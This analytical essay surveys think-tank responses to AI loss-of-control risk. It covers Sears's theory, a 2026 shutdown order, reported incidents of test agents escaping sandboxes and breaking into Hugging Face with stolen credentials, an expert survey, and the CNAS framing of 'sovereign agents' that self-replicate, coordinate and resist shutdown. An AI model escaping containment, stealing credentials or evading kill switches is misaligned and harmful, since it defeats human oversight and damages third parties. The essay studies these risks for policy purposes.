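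The institutes' remits support part of this case. Neither list of dangers includes faulty targeting, although a weapon already in use is a more "demonstrable" risk than chatbot help with a virus. The 2026 trial with novices found no clear effect from such help. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* also noted that the British institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and took this as a sign of growing interest in using advanced AI for defence.

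It is harder to show that one concern crowded out the other. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that the three systems in Gaza are not general-purpose models of the kind the rules were about, so the deaths there are evidence of what military AI can do, but they don't show that better rules for general-purpose models would have prevented them. The security think tanks can also correctly answer that they studied failures of military AI long before they took up biological misuse, though they wrote much less about civilians whose phone records might put them on a target list.

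The criticism of people who fear extinction fits some of them better than others. Rendall and colleagues oppose the race mainly because they take the danger of extinction seriously.

### Why great powers neglect a common danger

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears asked why governments that spend so much on security do so little about threats to everyone. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints summaries of his work. Sears studied attempts to put atomic energy under international control from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. In each case, one account of the danger put humanity's survival first and another put the nation's first. He found that common action fails when leaders come to fear their rival more than the shared threat.

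He thought three conditions influenced which account won: how stable the balance of power was, how much influence domestic groups had and what leaders personally believed about the threat. A think tank can change only the last two through persuasion.

The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the biological weapons treaty during the Cold War, so rivalry does not always prevail. But the Soviet Union secretly kept making the weapons, which shows the risk of trusting a rival to comply. Three cases cannot settle whether the national account causes the failure. Intense rivalry might cause both the account and the failure, in which case changing how officials talk about AI would achieve little. Researchers could test this by looking for periods when leaders began to describe a danger differently while rivalry stayed the same.

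Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, responded to Sears by asking whether a policy of putting humanity first would safeguard humanity or globalise power. One risk is that if emergency powers were held in the name of everyone on Earth, nobody outside would be left to check them.

Sears thought it inconsistent for a state to pursue its own survival while tolerating threats to all humanity, because no nation can outlive the species. Katzke and Futerman disagree. In their example, American leaders see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape and threaten humanity's survival, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. They regard Chinese domination as no better than extinction. A government concerned only with its own survival would then build the system and accept the risk to everyone.

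The example is the strongest defence of the national view, but small changes to its assumptions would reverse the decision. Inspections that reduced the 20% to less than 10% would favour holding back. The original figures would also favour holding back if China were sure to keep control of its system and American leaders thought domination less than half as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took that view of domination when scientists feared that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

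## June–December 2026: How think tanks responded when AI agents broke out of tests

Until the summer of 2026, critics and defenders of the security approach to AI argued mostly from theory, history and simulations. Then they had real events to argue about. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two leading models, and in July and August several AI developers disclosed that agents being tested had broken into other organisations' computers.

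### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. It restored public access to Fable 5 on 30 June. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Rasser (2026) writes that Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive then told the Treasury Secretary.

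Rasser objected that the government had no option between silence and a worldwide shutdown. He wanted Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers it could tailor to the problem. He expected critics to say that industry or politicians would capture such an agency. He answered that the June order was already a kind of capture, because the government had used one company's unvalidated claims to decide what happened to another's product. The order's legal basis was also doubtful, because it relied on export rules, and the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on American servers.

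*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, described the order as a possible first step towards treating AI development as a security matter. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, people abroad worried mainly about Washington's power to switch models off, and less about what the models could do.

The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it and controlled access to the models. Neither condition would hold for an agent that had left its developer's machines.

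### The summer's break-outs

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in a test of hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The commentary *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that one of the models running the agents was still secret. METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported one on 4 August. On 6 August, WIRED reported that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had also escaped.

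These cases are stronger evidence than the staged shutdown and blackmail tests of 2025 because the agents attacked real targets. But the agents had been working on hacking tasks, so the incidents reveal less about how an agent doing ordinary office work would behave. IST also asked what the test instructions had said, since a badly worded instruction can make a model appear to misbehave.

Some of the first commentary on the break-in at Hugging Face focused on human attackers. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quoted a security executive who expected hackers to use AI agents to make their existing operations cheaper and faster. That forecast was reasonable, but it was about people directing agents, and nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

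In *Control Failure*, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, drew the other lesson, that policymakers should plan for AI models that decide on their own to do harm. FAI also wanted outside experts to watch development inside AI companies, because rules that apply only when a company releases a model would miss harm from models it uses internally, such as OpenAI's secret model.

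On 7 August, Siskind (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington institute, called for stronger federal oversight in *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* and complained that barely anyone had treated the escape as a scandal. The complaint was a little unfair, because by then members of a House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records.

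### What 111 practitioners expected

IST surveyed 111 national security specialists just before the break-outs became public. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers, which IST collected between 30 April and 15 July. OpenAI's disclosure came six days later, so the survey cannot measure the reaction to it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the project.

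About 87% of the respondents had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Nearly half had worked at the Defense Department and about a third in the Executive Office of the President. They answered more than 70 questions on AI timelines, warfare, policy and specialised fields.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | 87% said at least 10%. The median was 33%, and the middle half ranged from 15% to 75% |
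| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050? | 40% said at least 5%, and about a quarter said at least 10% |
| When will AGI-like systems arrive? | 63% said by 2032, and 80% by 2035 |
| What are the top three AI threats to national security? | 72% included misuse by adversaries, 51% automated disinformation, and 39% people gradually ceding agency to AI |
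| Could operators stop an agent that exceeded its limits and restore safe behaviour? | 48% said it depends entirely on implementation, 26% thought it difficult or impossible, and nobody was highly confident |

The 87% figure is easy to misread, because someone who thinks people will probably keep control can still put the chance of losing it at 10%. The survey's web page at IST says 33% of respondents expected a loss of control, but in the full report 33% is the median estimate of its probability.

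The web page also describes the scenario as one in which people have no way to regain control. Yet most respondents put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 below 5%. Together, these answers suggest that a typical respondent thought a permanent loss of control fairly likely within a decade but expected it to kill fewer than 10 million people. Some may believe this, while others may have had something milder than a permanent loss in mind.

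IST also emphasised that 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe "at or above" the level they would accept. Elsewhere the report makes the stronger claim that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit, but the 61% includes people whose estimate exactly matched their limit.

According to the survey's foreword, IST chose the sample size to keep the audience from being too biased in either direction, but a larger sample does not remove bias in who takes part. IST sought out experienced specialists, and 93% of those who answered had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. If people who put the chance of losing control at 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share among those IST approached would be about 69%, not 87%. The finding that most of these specialists took the risk seriously could therefore hold despite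 considerable bias, but it does not extend to officials who never work on AI. The headline of DiMolfetta's (2026) Nextgov article, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, sensibly gives a number of people rather than a share of officials.

### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

A few weeks later, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who had recently joined OpenAI, clarified what had happened in July by distinguishing rogue agents from sovereign ones. Ball (2026), in *On the Loose*, called the agents at Hugging Face rogue because they acted without any human's knowledge or approval. They were not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, where somebody could have shut them down, and they did not copy themselves or look for other computers to run on.

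Ball took the idea of sovereignty from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a March paper that used the term for AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without people. Such an agent decides what to do, buys its own computing power, moves between hosts and adapts to changes. It need not be rogue. An agent with no owner might sell translations and pay its server bills honestly, while another might steal to pay for copies of itself in several countries.

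Ball considered sovereign agents inevitable because many of the abilities they need also make AI useful to businesses, and because he had met people who intended to release such agents deliberately. But he noted that advanced AI models are expensive to run, which limits how far they can spread. He was unsure whether agents could earn enough to become numerous, and expected many to turn to crime. His case that some sovereign agents will exist is therefore much stronger than any case that there will be many.

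He opposed a complete ban because it would push lawful agents into crime, much as drug prohibition made the drug trade worse. Instead, he wanted every agent to carry a permanent identifier so that people could trace its actions to an owner. If an agent had no owner and committed crimes, they could use the identifier to freeze its assets and shut it out of the legal economy. He also wanted strict limits on what ownerless agents could do in the physical world, such as operating construction machinery.

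This plan relies on identifiers that agents cannot steal, but the agents at Hugging Face stole passwords and access keys. It also assumes that agents respond to incentives roughly as people do, though a misaligned agent might obey the law only until it no longer needed to.

### CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*

In late October, CNAS published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. *Sovereign Agents* defines a sovereign agent as one that operates outside human control and pursues "open-ended, evolving survival", according to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a summary on an AI-written blog. A merely persistent agent also operates outside human control, but has a fixed goal that it can finish.

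CNAS listed seven capabilities, of which the first two give an agent minimal sovereignty and the other five expand it. The reports by Ball, METR and others about July show how far OpenAI's agents were from having these capabilities.

| Capability | Level | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its own model and computing power running | Minimal | No, they depended on OpenAI's machines |
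| Change its own goals | Minimal | No sign of it |
| Acquire resources | Expanded | Partly, because they stole passwords and access keys |
| Grow a population spread over many hosts | Expanded | No, they did not copy their weights |
| Coordinate with other agents | Expanded | Yes |
| Resist shutdown | Expanded | No sign of it |
| Improve itself | Expanded | No sign of it |

The agents had one of the more advanced capabilities on the list and part of another, but neither of the basic ones, so agents can acquire these capabilities out of order. A company that watched only for an agent trying to host itself might miss a group of agents that had already learned to cooperate and steal credentials.

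CNAS's distinction between persistent and sovereign agents may also be hard to maintain. Ball pointed out that, because of instrumental convergence, an agent with a fixed goal that takes years to achieve may also try to survive. The distinction works best for short tasks, after which a persistent agent would presumably stop. Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) described the danger as agents that never stop.

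### Whether the loss would be irreversible

CNAS described the result as "proliferation with no kill switch". People can't stop an agent that runs on many hosts by turning off one machine, and any copies they fail to remove can multiply again.

Whether people could still win depends on how quickly they delete copies and how quickly the surviving copies multiply. Suppose 1,000 copies are running and defenders delete 90% of them each month. If each of the 100 survivors makes five new copies before the next sweep, the total falls to 600, then 360, and keeps shrinking. If each makes 12, it rises to 1,300. Growth requires money and computing power, so defenders could also slow it by making stolen accounts harder to use. But even if they deleted every running copy, they might miss a dormant one. The outcome could be "irreversible," but that does not follow from the definition alone.

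CNAS also wrote that if sovereign agents "are not already possible, they will be soon". This is hard to disprove because "soon" has no date. The July incidents don't show whether such agents are possible, because agents that made no attempt to copy themselves may have lacked the ability or had no reason to try. Ball thought current systems might already have the necessary abilities.

CNAS recommended that developers and government agencies build test networks with no internet connection, where researchers could see whether an agent can sustain itself. It also wanted AI companies to name and test for sovereign agents in their safety frameworks, and lawmakers to require incident reports. Hermes objected that the report's framing went further than the evidence supported, but considered the recommendations useful even against the smaller failures of that summer.

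CNAS also wanted Congress to make people who release sovereign agents liable for the harm the agents cause. Liability would give a company with assets a strong reason to be careful, but would hardly deter someone who released an agent anonymously or from abroad.

It proposed responding to an outbreak through a public-private body modeled on the Conficker Working Group, which brought companies and researchers together against a computer worm in 2009. The group largely stopped the worm's makers from sending it new instructions, but millions of computers were still infected more than a year later. A sovereign agent needs no instructions from its makers, so cutting off their communication with it would not disable it.

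A 2024 CNAS proposal might do more. It called for AI chips that run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would cut off an agent's computing power wherever it was running. Axios reported that versions of this technology exist, but CNAS thought they would need stronger protection against determined attempts to bypass them. Chips without the feature could also keep running an agent for years.

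### Oversight, detection and the risk from governments' own agents

Most of the other writers wanted outside checks on AI companies. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, published in the law and national security journal Just Security, Richards and Arrington (2026) argued for independent oversight on the grounds that governments now regard advanced AI as a strategic national asset. That argument could also support secrecy, since governments usually guard such assets closely.

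An August article in the security publication Just Security, on the government's own AI agents, described misalignment as already present in cyber operations and the summer's incidents as warnings that people could learn from with little harm done. An agent ordered to attack foreign networks could do far more damage if its operators lost control of it, and might escalate a conflict. Rendall and colleagues had accused analysts of leaving out the danger that a country could lose control of its own system, which this article examined.

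Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, applied the idea of sovereign agents to catalytic war, an old problem in nuclear strategy. In such a war, a third party deliberately draws two nuclear powers into conflict because it expects to gain. The third party is usually a smaller state, an ally or a terrorist group, but Panda suggested that it could be an AI. An agent that depends on data centres and power stations would risk destroying itself in a nuclear war, so it might gain more from a crisis that distracted both governments. In a war or a crisis, the two governments would need to work out quickly that neither had started it.

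On 3 December, IST's Verma (2026) argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies had moved quickly to contain their agents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control had not kept up. The emphasis on detection is unsurprising, since Verma had helped design IST's warning levels. It is also a useful correction to plans built around kill switches, which work only if someone knows when to use them.

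| Source | Date in 2026 | Main danger | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | 23 July | Arbitrary government action | A review agency created by law |
| Siskind | 7 August | Models that escape | Stronger federal oversight |
| Ball | About 1 September | Agents with no owner | Permanent identifiers |
| Richards and Arrington | 28 September | Strategic technology without adequate checks | Independent oversight |
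| CNAS | Late October | Agents that pursue their own survival | Required reporting, liability and isolated tests |
| Verma | 3 December | A loss of control that nobody notices | Better detection |

### What July changed

Much of this work had begun before the break-outs. IST published its warning method in February. In March, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) advised CAISI on the security of AI agents, seven months before their report on sovereign agents. The Federation of American Scientists published *Converging Risks* in May. In *When AI Agents Attack*, published by Carnegie Europe on 6 July, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) urged the EU to monitor autonomous agents in real time and to depend less on American models.

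Goldstein, of the Council on Foreign Relations, had warned that spring in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* about both misuse and models that go rogue. He expected political deadlock in Washington to last for years, so he wanted the leading AI companies to agree on common tests and pay for a shared, independent research centre. The summer's disclosures support his view that these companies are unusually open about their failures, but also make it harder to rely on the companies to prevent such failures.

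The clearest sign of a change in policy advice came from CNAS. In November 2025, Egan and colleagues preferred to start with voluntary reporting. Less than a year later, Egan and Withers joined Hayum in asking lawmakers to require incident reports and impose liability. The July break-in probably influenced them, since their report cited the summer's incidents as warning shots. But AI agents had also become much more capable since November.

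Prominent responses by RAND, CSIS or CSET to the break-outs are hard to find. RAND published papers on related problems, covering secure data centres in August and superintelligence in September, but it had almost certainly begun work of that size before July. Large institutes can take months to research and review a report, so the lack of a prominent response by early December is only weak evidence that they weren't interested. RAND had also rehearsed a much worse escape in its Robot Insurgency exercise more than a year earlier.
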